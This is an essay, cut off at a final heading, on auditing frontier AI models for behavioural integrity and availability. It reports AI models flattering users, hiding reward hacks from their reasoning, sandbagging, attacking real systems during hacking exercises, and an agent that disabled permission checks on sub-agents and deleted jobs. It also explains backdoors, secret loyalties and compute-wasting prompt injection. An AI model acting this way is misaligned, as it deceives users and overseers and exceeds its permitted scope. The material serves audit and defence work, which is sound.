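Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer secretly adds a few thousand post-training examples that teach the model to favour the business interests of an investor its users have never heard of. A colleague approves the dataset after a quick look, a manager approves the release, and the company signs the weights. When an auditor tests the live servers, every hash matches and every change was approved beforehand. The live model's answers also match those of the reference copy, because both have the same bias.

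This model has file integrity but lacks behavioural integrity. A model has behavioural integrity when it acts as its developer specified and disclosed, with no hidden or unintended conduct. An auditor needs a specification to compare the conduct with. The developer must also disclose it, because otherwise they could write the investor's advantage into a private document and pass the test.

A model can have any of several better-known properties and still lack behavioural integrity.

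| Property | Meaning | A model that has it but lacks behavioural integrity |
|---|---|---|
| File integrity | The weights are bit for bit the approved ones. | The approved weights contain a backdoor. |
| Accuracy | The answers are correct. | It gets exam questions right, but recommends the investor's product whenever several would do. |
| Robustness | Unusual or hostile inputs don't throw it off. | It resists every trick prompt and favours the investor in ordinary conversation. |
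| Alignment | It pursues aims that people would endorse. | It quietly ignores a published rule that it judges harmful. |

Behavioural integrity is also a fairly modest property, because it doesn't require a model's outputs to be true. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer that trains its model to say that elephants can fly. A user who reads this gets what the developer intended. If the developer had also disclosed the policy, the model would have behavioural integrity.

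### When somebody planted the behaviour

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes the model worse, for instance less intelligent or more expensive to run. They consider it relatively easy to detect, because performance monitoring and standard capability tests should reveal it. Subversion, which they divide into three levels, makes the model work for the attacker.

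Banerjee and Aarne were least worried about systematic ideological bias, since ordinary evaluations can detect it. A basic backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears, but a model with a sophisticated secret loyalty needs no trigger because it works out how to advance the attacker's interests in any situation. They thought that current models lacked the awareness and agency to do this, but might soon acquire them.

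The paper's main scenario shows why an auditor can't rely on examining one answer at a time. In this scenario, set in 2028, a poisoned coding model adds exploitable bugs only when it recognises American software, and so few that they look like ordinary mistakes. The developer takes nine months to find out. No single bug would prove that the model was poisoned, but an auditor might notice the pattern by giving the model matched tasks, half with American markings, and comparing the bug rates.

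*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model more broadly, as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. That actor could be a hostile state or one of the developer's own executives. Researchers have already trained secret loyalties into openly available models, and those models then passed black-box audits, where the auditor can only send prompts and read answers. The paper also mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though this alone doesn't prove that anyone planted the behaviour.

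According to the paper, defenders have one advantage because every secret loyalty has a beneficiary. An auditor can write pairs of equally good business proposals, attach the investor's name to one proposal in each pair at random, and count how often the model prefers it. An impartial model would choose the investor's proposal about half the time. If the model chose it in 240 of 400 comparisons, chance would be a very poor explanation, because an impartial model would produce a result that lopsided less than once in 10,000 such tests.

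The auditor has to guess the beneficiary, though, and testing many names produces false alarms. Testing 500 names at the usual 5% significance level would flag about 25 of them even if the model had no loyalties. The auditor should therefore repeat the test on the flagged names with new proposals. The test could still miss a loyalty that appears only in certain circumstances.

### When nobody planted it

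In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that led it to flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

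OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. No release test measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the sycophancy was clear. Engineers changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

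An auditor testing change control would have found very little wrong with the update. It had a purpose, test results, an expert review and an approval, in the right order. The people who changed the model had the authority to do so, but the updated model's behaviour contradicted their own specification.

Google had a different kind of accident, involving reward hacking, which is taking a shortcut that earns reward in training without properly doing the task. For example, a programming model might rewrite a test so that faulty code passes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted at length in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and not part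 of any production model.

During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

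Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, from 100 to 126. The number mentioned in the model's reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number left out would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen a modest improvement.

### Whether the triad already covers this

The developer in each of these cases has a model that does the wrong thing, but security specialists don't agree on whether it has lost integrity in the sense of the triad. Villa and colleagues think the triad is still the most meaningful way to describe AI failures, both with an attacker and without one. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

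1. Developers design an AI system to be helpful and harmless.
2. A test, which they call φ, returns true if a given result is both and false if it isn't.
3. Integrity includes preventing incorrect or unreliable responses, as well as tampering.
4. A model that gives such responses has therefore lost integrity, whether or not anybody attacked it.

The second premise is the weakest. Villa and colleagues themselves say that nobody can define correctness or usefulness algorithmically for a general-purpose system. Assuming φ is still reasonable in a mathematical framework, because one can prove that a design is secure relative to a test without having the test, but an auditor needs the actual test. Who writes the test also matters. Villa and colleagues observe that, without regulation, the developer has unique authority over what counts as true and ethical. If an executive who plants a loyalty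 in the model also decides what φ accepts, the model will pass the test despite that loyalty.

The third premise stretches integrity well beyond the federal definition, which covers improper modification or destruction. A model that has always been bad at arithmetic gives incorrect responses, but nobody has modified it. Villa and colleagues also use φ to capture confidentiality and availability, so an auditor can't tell from a false result which of the three goals the system missed.

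The opposing argument starts from how auditors test integrity in practice:

1. An asset loses integrity by departing from a correct state.
2. An auditor detects the departure by comparing the asset with a record of that state.
3. A newly trained model has no such record, because no correct version of its behaviour ever existed.
4. Bad behaviour is therefore a different kind of failure and needs a property of its own.

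Here the argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is only partly true. OpenAI could compare GPT-4o with an earlier version, and went back to that version. Google could compare its model at the end of the run with the model at the start. But an earlier version isn't necessarily a correct one. Google's model was already hiding 11.2% of its hacks at the start, so a comparison could show that it got worse but not that it had ever been sound. The argument is most persuasive for a loyalty that entered during a model's first training, because every later version may have inherited it.

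When there is no original to compare a model's behaviour with, auditors can test it against a written specification. This is a much looser standard than a hash, because people can disagree about whether a particular compliment breaks a rule like "Don't flatter the user", and no document covers every situation. But auditors often work with standards of this kind, such as accounting rules that require a "reasonable" estimate.

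A compromise is to keep the triad and add to it, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) does. It splits integrity into four parts, covering the model, its outputs, their provenance, and "semantic integrity", which means that the model behaves as the developer aligned it to across languages, phrasings and time. It also adds authenticity (people can identify synthetic output), non-repudiation (someone can prove that an interaction took place) and accountability (it is clear which company answers for what).

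None of the three additions would have exposed the flattering GPT-4o, although accountability would help establish who had to fix it. Testing for semantic integrity would come much closer to exposing it, since the model's behaviour changed over time. An auditor who tests only for consistency could still miss the investor's model, because a loyalty present from the start may affect its behaviour in the same way in every language and every month.

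Older proposals to extend the triad have a similar gap. In the 1990s the security consultant Donn Parker added possession, authenticity and utility. A thief who takes a sealed envelope but never opens it violates possession, and an encrypted file whose owner has lost the key lacks utility. Utility also covers part of the GPT-4o case, because an adviser that praises every plan is less useful. But none of the three additions covers the investor's model, which is authentic, in the developer's possession and useful to nearly everyone who pays for it. One could stretch possession to cover a model that follows a stranger's wishes, but Parker meant control over the information itself.

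The table applies three definitions of integrity to four cases.

| Case | Federal definition | Banerjee and Aarne: no "secret or unauthorized modifications" | Villa and colleagues: no incorrect or unreliable responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's web page plants a backdoor | Not a failure, since nobody altered a record | Failure | Failure once the trigger appears |
| An executive secretly orders a loyalty | Failure only if the order was "improper" | Failure, because it is secret | Failure unless the executive controls the test |
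| GPT-4o flatters its users | Not a failure | Not a failure | Failure |
| A misdirected penalty teaches a model to hack silently | Arguable, since the change was a mistake | Arguable, since nobody authorised it | Failure if the shortcut makes the result unreliable |

All four are failures of behavioural integrity. An auditor can treat this as a branch of integrity, as Villa and colleagues' argument suggests, if they report it separately from file integrity. If the auditor had checked only hashes and approvals, a single line reading "integrity: no exceptions" would mislead a customer, who would reasonably assume it also covered the model's behaviour.

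### What 3,000 clean answers prove

The most direct test is to compare the model's answers with its written specification. Before prompting the model, the auditor can list every rule in the specification and check whether each has a release test with a pass mark, and whether failing that test can stop a launch. At OpenAI in April 2025, this check would have shown that no release test covered the rule against sycophancy.

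The auditor then runs the tests, and the 3/n limit for testing data filters applies here too. If the model gives clean answers to 3,000 random prompts, the auditor can be 95% confident that it breaks a given rule on fewer than about 0.1% of prompts. At 10 million requests a day, the model could still break that rule almost 10,000 times daily, so the auditor needs a far larger sample for serious violations.

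The conclusion also holds only for prompts like those sampled. An attacker's trigger might be a random string of eight letters and digits, of which there are about 218 trillion. Even if each of the 3,000 prompts contained one such string, the chance of hitting the trigger would be about one in 73 billion. The attacker knows the string and can use it in every request, so the failure rate on those requests may be 100% without contradicting the test result, which covers a different set of prompts.

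### The theorem about undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, given standard assumptions in cryptography, an auditor can't find the triggers for some backdoors, however clever the prompts. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or reject loans. The company wants to sell applicants a secret service that makes tiny changes to an application, such as changing the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it.

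Their first result applies to any classifier. The dishonest company adds a check for whether small details of the input form a valid digital signature. When they do, the classifier gives whatever answer the company wants. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Seeing some such inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

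This result has three assumptions:

- The signature scheme is secure.
- The tester has a realistic amount of computing power.
- The tester can only submit inputs and read outputs.

The last one matters most to an auditor. The first result doesn't rule out that someone who can inspect the classifier's internals could spot the part that checks signatures.

The second result does cover a tester who has the complete model and its training data, but only for two simple types of model. These are models that use random Fourier features (a fixed set of randomly chosen wave-like functions) and neural networks with a single hidden layer. The company uses the agreed data and follows the training procedure faithfully, tampering only with the random numbers that the procedure starts from. To tell the tampered model from a clean one, the tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that specialists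 believe is infeasible. This is either a lattice problem or planted clique, the task of finding a hidden, fully connected group in a large random network.

Large language models belong to neither type, so the second result doesn't show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a frontier model. But access to the weights and data clearly isn't always enough to find one. The result is also a reason for auditors to pay attention to random seeds. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the checker could supply the random numbers and the trainer could prove that it used them. Such proofs are unrealistic for a frontier run at present because they require considerably more computation than the training itself. Having an outsider choose the seed, and logging it, would be an easy partial measure.

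*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) is more encouraging for defenders. It considers an attacker whose secret rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels, meaning the responses attached to the poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can learn it the same way. The attacker can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fit the theory, since no setting produced a backdoor that worked for the attacker and that the defender couldn't learn.

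However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and an auditor usually has none before an incident. Kaneko's theorem concerns working out a backdoor's rule, which comes after discovering that the backdoor exists. It helps most once somebody has found the first few triggered inputs, because a developer that knows the rule can block triggers nobody has used yet. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly, but signing and hashing help in that case, provided the edit happens after the developer has signed a clean version.

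### Auditing games

Researchers measure how well audits find hidden behaviour by planting it in a model and having auditors look for it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret. Three of the four teams that audited the model without being told the goal found it.

Human teams can play such a game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore repeated it with an AI auditor, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal calculations. It found the goal in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it stuck with an early theory. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Interpretability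 tools and the training data search were key to finding the goal, and an outside auditor with only customer access has neither.

A larger experiment makes the value of examining a model's internals less certain. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties and opposition to AI regulation, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An AI auditor that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had a second AI model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internals helped on some models but did worse overall than the best tools that only used prompts.

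These rates are generous because the auditor could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. They also varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. On models trained on documents about themselves, the auditor succeeded more than 80% of the time with the best tool. On models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, that tool's advantage largely disappeared. The two studies used different models and different AI auditors, so they don't settle how useful interpretability is. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the auditing agent sometimes failed to use good evidence from a tool, a problem that may shrink with better agents.

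The auditors did worse against opponents who were trying hard to beat them. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. The team classified one model correctly, and two when it was allowed further methods. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. The team first flagged all three honest models, so false alarms were a large part of the problem.

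Auditors did best when the model wasn't hiding its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, but not to conceal it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. One researcher, working with an AI auditor, classified all five correctly within two hours.

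The AI auditor by itself flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It produced about 2,100 transcripts, and its summaries of individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage. The average scores obscured this evidence because even the harmless versions misbehaved fairly often in other ways. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. An auditor who reviews a developer's evaluation results should ask for the worst transcripts as well as the mean score, and read them.

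In all these games, somebody planted the behaviour and the auditors knew there might be something to find. Neither is true of a real audit, so the success rates don't carry over directly. An auditor can still use the method to test a particular company's audit team. A few of the developer's engineers secretly plant harmless quirks in ten test copies of the model, such as always preferring one fictional airline, and add some unaltered copies to check for false alarms. If the team finds eight of the ten quirks, its true success rate for quirks of that kind is probably between 44% and 97%. That range is wide, but most developers' audits currently include no such estimate.

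### Scanning the weights for a backdoor

In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that looks for backdoors without being given the trigger or its effect. It relies on three signs. First, a backdoored model's attention to the trigger is almost independent of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes unusually predictable once the trigger appears. Second, backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples more strongly than their other training data, so the scanner can extract fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. Third, an incomplete or misspelled trigger often works, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact string.

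The scanner collects memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how strongly they produce these signs. It needs no extra training, so running it takes fairly little compute. Microsoft tested it on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, and reports that it worked well with few false alarms.

Frontier models are far larger than that. The scanner also needs the weights, so a customer couldn't run it on Claude or GPT, although an auditor working inside the developer could. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code is harder to reconstruct because the text differs each time. A secret loyalty may have no trigger string to find. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

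An auditor can check the scanner on the developer's own systems by having engineers put a harmless backdoor into a copy of the production model and then scanning the copy. If the scanner misses the planted backdoor, its clean result on the production model is very weak evidence that the model has none.

### Reviewing what training rewarded

A review of training data can reveal where a behaviour came from, but reviewers are unlikely to find a few poisoned documents by reading. They have a better chance of finding problems in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts practice tasks, software scores the attempts, and the scores determine how the weights change. Each task and its scoring program form an environment. A flawed environment can teach a model to cheat even if nobody wrote anything malicious.

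Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes failures of this kind. In February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. In some other runs, the company had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning, the same type of mistake as Google's. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

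To see how much this matters, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's publicly available models didn't misbehave to the same degree in those simulations. This is fairly strong evidence that flawed environments can cause serious misconduct, though a normal training run would contain far fewer of them.

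An auditor can test both weaknesses. The auditor has an independent reviewer recheck a sample of the dismissed warnings. For the reasoning, the auditor puts a unique harmless phrase into the reasoning part of a sample transcript, runs the transcript through the scoring software, and checks whether the phrase reaches any program that affects the reward. This second test takes minutes, and repeating it after every change to the software would be a sensible control. It might well have caught Google's misdirected penalty before the run began.

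### The audit that gave no warning

In 2026 Anthropic learned that several of its models had broken into real computer systems. Four incidents happened during hacking exercises that the same outside company had built. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, which is standard in such tests.

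In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a similar name to the exercise's fictional target. An internal research model stopped when it identified its target as real. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has studied less closely.

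Nobody had altered these models, and no outsider had planted the behaviour. Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise or had tried to conceal their actions. But it judged the behaviour misaligned and said its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company had seen milder recklessness and biased reasoning in its models, but it had never tested them on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and could not be solved within its permitted scope.

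Afterwards Anthropic built a simulation of such an exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. At 80%, a single run before release would probably have revealed the problem. At 30%, five runs would have had an 83% chance. The audit therefore needed the right scenario much more than it needed a larger sample, and another 3,000 clean answers to other prompts would have added nothing. (The simulation isn't a perfect guide to the real internet, as Anthropic acknowledges.)

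Anthropic first said on July 30 that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, basing this on what the models had written in their reasoning. It later re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

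Auditors already have a rule that inquiry isn't sufficient by itself, and reading a model's reasoning is a form of inquiry, like asking a payroll clerk how changes get approved. Re-running the model with altered evidence is closer to re-performance. Software that reads the reasoning has the same weakness as people who read it. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The company's live blocking monitors, which can stop an action before it happens, caught such behaviour reliably in tests.

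Finding all the incidents was difficult too. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth case because the company had overlooked a set of exercises with internet access. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of a connection. This second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate independently, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

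An auditor could look for the next gap of this kind by comparing two lists. The first, drawn from the developer's logs, describes the situations in which its models actually work, including internal tests and outside partners' systems. It records which tools the models have, what they can access, and whether the task is possible. The second list describes the situations in the pre-release tests in the same terms. Any combination of these conditions that is common or dangerous in the first list and missing from the second is a finding, even if the models passed every test the company ran.

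## Availability: keeping the model, its training and its safeguards running

A frontier developer has to keep four things available, and any one of them can fail while the others work. Customers need the service that answers their requests, which is the only one of the four that public status pages cover. Engineers need computing power to train new models and a copy of the weights that they can load. The safeguards around a model, such as the classifiers that block dangerous requests, have to run whenever the model does.

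### What an uptime figure counts

Uptime is the share of a period during which a service works. Over a year, a target of 99% allows 87.6 hours of outage, 99.9% allows 8.76 hours, and 99.99% allows about 53 minutes. A company could meet the 99.9% target with a one-minute outage every day or with a single outage that lasts a whole working day. An auditor therefore also needs to test against the longest single outage the company will accept.

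Anthropic (2026) reported on its status page that claude.ai, its chat service, had 98.82% uptime over the 90 days to June 10. Anthropic (2026) reported 99.36% for the 90 days to August 26. OpenAI (2026) reported 99.91% for ChatGPT between December 2025 and March 2026. The table converts these percentages, and those for the two companies' APIs, into outage time over 90 days.

| Service | Period | Uptime | Outage per 90 days |
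|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | 90 days to June 10, 2026 | 98.82% | 25.5 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to June 10, 2026 | 99.17% | 17.9 hours |
| claude.ai | 90 days to August 26, 2026 | 99.36% | 13.8 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to August 26, 2026 | 99.46% | 11.7 hours |
| ChatGPT | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% | 1.9 hours |
| OpenAI APIs | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 13 minutes |

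OpenAI's figures predate July's disruptions. On July 25, its API, ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex all had errors at once, the company's fourth disruption in four days, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI also warns that it aggregates the figures across all subscription tiers, models and types of error. If ten models counted equally and one failed for 20 hours, the average outage would be two hours, but a customer who depended on the failed model would have lost all 20.

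The share of hours in which OpenAI had any incident open greatly overstates its outages. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026), from an independent tracker, puts that share at 58% for July 2026. In the first 17 days of November, OpenAI had an incident open for 194 hours, and for about 93 of those hours one of the open incidents was a problem with payments from some US business Mastercards.

Several outages hit many products together. Anthropic's *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service* (2025) records one on October 3, 2025, that took over two hours to fix. Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026) describes another on April 28, 2026, that lasted 78 minutes and also affected the separate government service. Users couldn't get into claude.ai, and API requests failed authentication. Login problems recurred in August and November.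 When products share a login system, its failure can make them all unavailable even if the models are running.

### Too much demand, and requests that waste computing power

The federal definition of availability requires "timely" access, so a service can fail it by being slow. In the simplest model of a queue, with one server and random arrivals, the average wait is

W = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where s is the average time to handle a request and ρ is the share of capacity in use. At 80% of capacity a request waits four times as long as it takes to handle, and at 95% it waits 19 times as long. Real model servers handle many requests together, so the exact numbers differ, but waits still rise steeply near full capacity. Beyond that point the company has to reject requests. On November 10, according to Anthropic (2026), its Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models returned "overloaded" errors for four minutes.

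Attackers can create this load without sending many requests. Zhou and colleagues describe prompts that make a model write until it reaches its length limit. An attacker can also put decoy problems on a web page. A reasoning model that reads the page works on them before answering the user's question. The answer stays the same, but in experiments it took up to 46 times as long. This attacker doesn't need an account, and whoever sent the request pays for the extra tokens.

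If 2% of requests involve such a page and each uses 46 times the normal computation, the total load rises by 90%. A limit on requests per customer doesn't help, because the number of requests hasn't changed. Capping the computation per request at five times the normal amount would limit the rise to 8%. The cap would also cut off some legitimate questions that need long reasoning, so a developer might sell a higher cap separately.

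Of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, only five dealt with availability and cost, and none of the 50 defences did, perhaps because researchers find caps and spending limits too ordinary to write papers about. An auditor therefore has little published evidence on how well these measures work against someone trying to get round them.

Renting from several cloud companies protects a developer if one of them fails, provided the others don't depend on the same component. In November a fault in Microsoft 365 disrupted Claude's access to customers' mail and calendars for about a day, and OpenAI reported similar trouble with its own Microsoft connection. A customer who kept ChatGPT as a backup for Claude would have had trouble reaching their mail through either.

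### The agent that deleted the jobs

Frequent checkpoints reduce the work lost when a training run stops, but they take time to save. A standard approximation for the best interval is

T ≈ √(2 × C × M)

where C is the time needed to save a checkpoint and M is the average time between failures. If saving takes one minute and the run fails every ten hours, engineers should save about every 35 minutes. Saving and repeating lost work would then take up about 6% of the run.

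This calculation covers hardware faults, but staff and their AI agents can also stop a run. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off. One of these deleted a large number of jobs (programs running or waiting to run on the cluster). No monitoring covered the employee's use of AI or the new agents. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic found out only because of the damage.

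Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. That is plausible, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a precedent in which the model, asked to end one evaluation job, also shut down others. But Anthropic acknowledges it can't confirm the explanation, because it has no monitoring record of what the agent did. It now has controls that would very likely have blocked the permission bypass, but its after-the-fact monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of the sensitive clusters.

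An auditor should ask whether an account that can delete jobs can also delete checkpoints. If it can, a mistake like this one could wipe out weeks of work instead of hours, so at least one copy of the checkpoints should be in storage that no training account can erase.

The developer also needs old checkpoints. While training the model that became Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic found that a bug in one dataset had taught the model to misbehave as well as to report misbehaviour. Fixing the bug largely corrected this, but the company still restarted training from a checkpoint that predated the dataset. It couldn't have done so if it had kept only its latest checkpoints. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) argued that restarting was the obvious choice rather than an abundance of caution.

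### Eleven months without a filter

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web, a setting meant for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have shown what the classifiers flagged.

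The service was fully available throughout, so an uptime figure would have shown nothing wrong. A better measure for a safeguard is coverage:

coverage = requests the filter examined ÷ requests it was supposed to examine

The developer has to calculate coverage separately for each route to the model. The contractors' traffic averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day. If the company had filtered another 100 million requests a day elsewhere, its overall coverage would have been 99.6%, even though none of the contractors' traffic was filtered.

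Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors and its own teams had sent on these platforms. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, in which people try to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

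The weak point is the other 348 red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic says that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. An attacker would therefore have had the best excuse for asking dangerous questions in those transcripts. Finding 30 clean transcripts doesn't rule out 30 or so bad ones among the rest, and staff could have read them all in a few days.

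Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Mowshowitz doubts the assumption that useful help takes many exchanges, since someone stuck on one step may need only one answer. Both find it more worrying that similar gaps may exist elsewhere.

Monitoring can also be running but check very little traffic. According to ai.rud.is, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in one type of traffic, and Anthropic checked only 0.2% of that traffic. If software selects each request independently at that rate, it has an 18% chance of checking at least one request from an incident with 100 requests, and an 86% chance for an incident with 1,000.

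### Should the model stop when its filter fails?

A system fails closed if it refuses requests when its filter isn't working, and fails open if it lets them through unchecked. Suppose the model and the filter each work 99.9% of the time, and their failures are independent. If the system fails closed, customers lose about 17.5 hours of service a year. If it fails open, they lose about 8.8 hours, but the model runs without a filter for about another 8.8.

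A spam filter can reasonably fail open, letting messages through when it breaks, but the case for failing closed is much stronger for a filter against biological weapons on a highly capable model. Anthropic held back general release of its Mythos-class models until the safeguards for Fable 5 were ready. If a developer judges a model too dangerous to release without a filter, it would be inconsistent to keep serving the model when the filter breaks.

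The main objection to blocking requests when the filter fails is that customers may depend on the service for urgent work. A developer can partly address this by sending their requests to a weaker model that doesn't need the filter. Blocking requests also means that anyone who can overload the filter could shut down the service, but if the system let requests through unfiltered, the same attacker could get past the filter, which is worse.

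Failing closed wouldn't have prevented the eleven-month gap, because a setting made the servers skip a filter that was still working. To prevent that, the servers would have to withhold every answer that lacked a result from the filter. Any exemption should need approval, expire after a fixed time, and leave the logging on.

Anthropic now runs a classifier in its test environments that blocks a model's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. The company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a similar classifier for them, which shows that it will sometimes give up availability for a safeguard. An auditor needs to test separately whether the classifier blocks the actions it detects and whether the task stops if the classifier crashes.

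A working filter also reduces availability, because it blocks some legitimate users. Zhou and colleagues cite a classifier system that raised the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computation. Even if only half of those extra refusals were mistakes, they would affect 0.19% of requests, more than the 0.1% that a 99.9% uptime target allows to fail. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes retraining a classifier to block far fewer harmless biology questions, none of which would have counted as downtime when blocked.

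### What a second copy costs

A second site makes the service more reliable but gives thieves another place to steal the weights. If each of n sites works a fraction a of the time, has a yearly chance p of theft, and is independent of the others, then

availability = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

chance of losing the weights = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Sites | Availability at 99% each | Outage per year | Yearly chance of theft at 1% each |
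|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 87.6 hours | 1% |
| 2 | 99.99% | 53 minutes | 1.99% |
| 3 | 99.9999% | 32 seconds | 2.97% |

The second site prevents almost 87 hours of outage a year but nearly doubles the chance of theft. The third adds almost as much risk of theft as the second but prevents less than an hour of outage. On these numbers, a developer has little reason to add a third site for reliability alone, though it may need one for capacity.

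Neither formula holds exactly, because real sites aren't independent. If every site relies on a login system that is down 0.1% of the time, adding sites can't raise availability above 99.9%. Shared weaknesses also make theft less likely than its formula predicts. If the most likely thief is an administrator who can already reach every site, another copy adds little risk, though a copy held by a new supplier with worse security adds more.

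Backups can avoid much of this conflict, since nobody needs to run them. The developer encrypts the backup and splits the key into three parts, so that any two parts can rebuild it and one alone reveals nothing. If each part is available 99% of the time, the key is available 99.97% of the time. If each part has a 1% yearly chance of theft, the chance that a thief gets two is about 0.03%. Both figures are better than for a single key, again assuming that the parts are lost or stolen independently. Splitting the key doesn't protect the copies used to serve customers, because the servers have to decrypt those weights to run them.

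### Withdrawing a model

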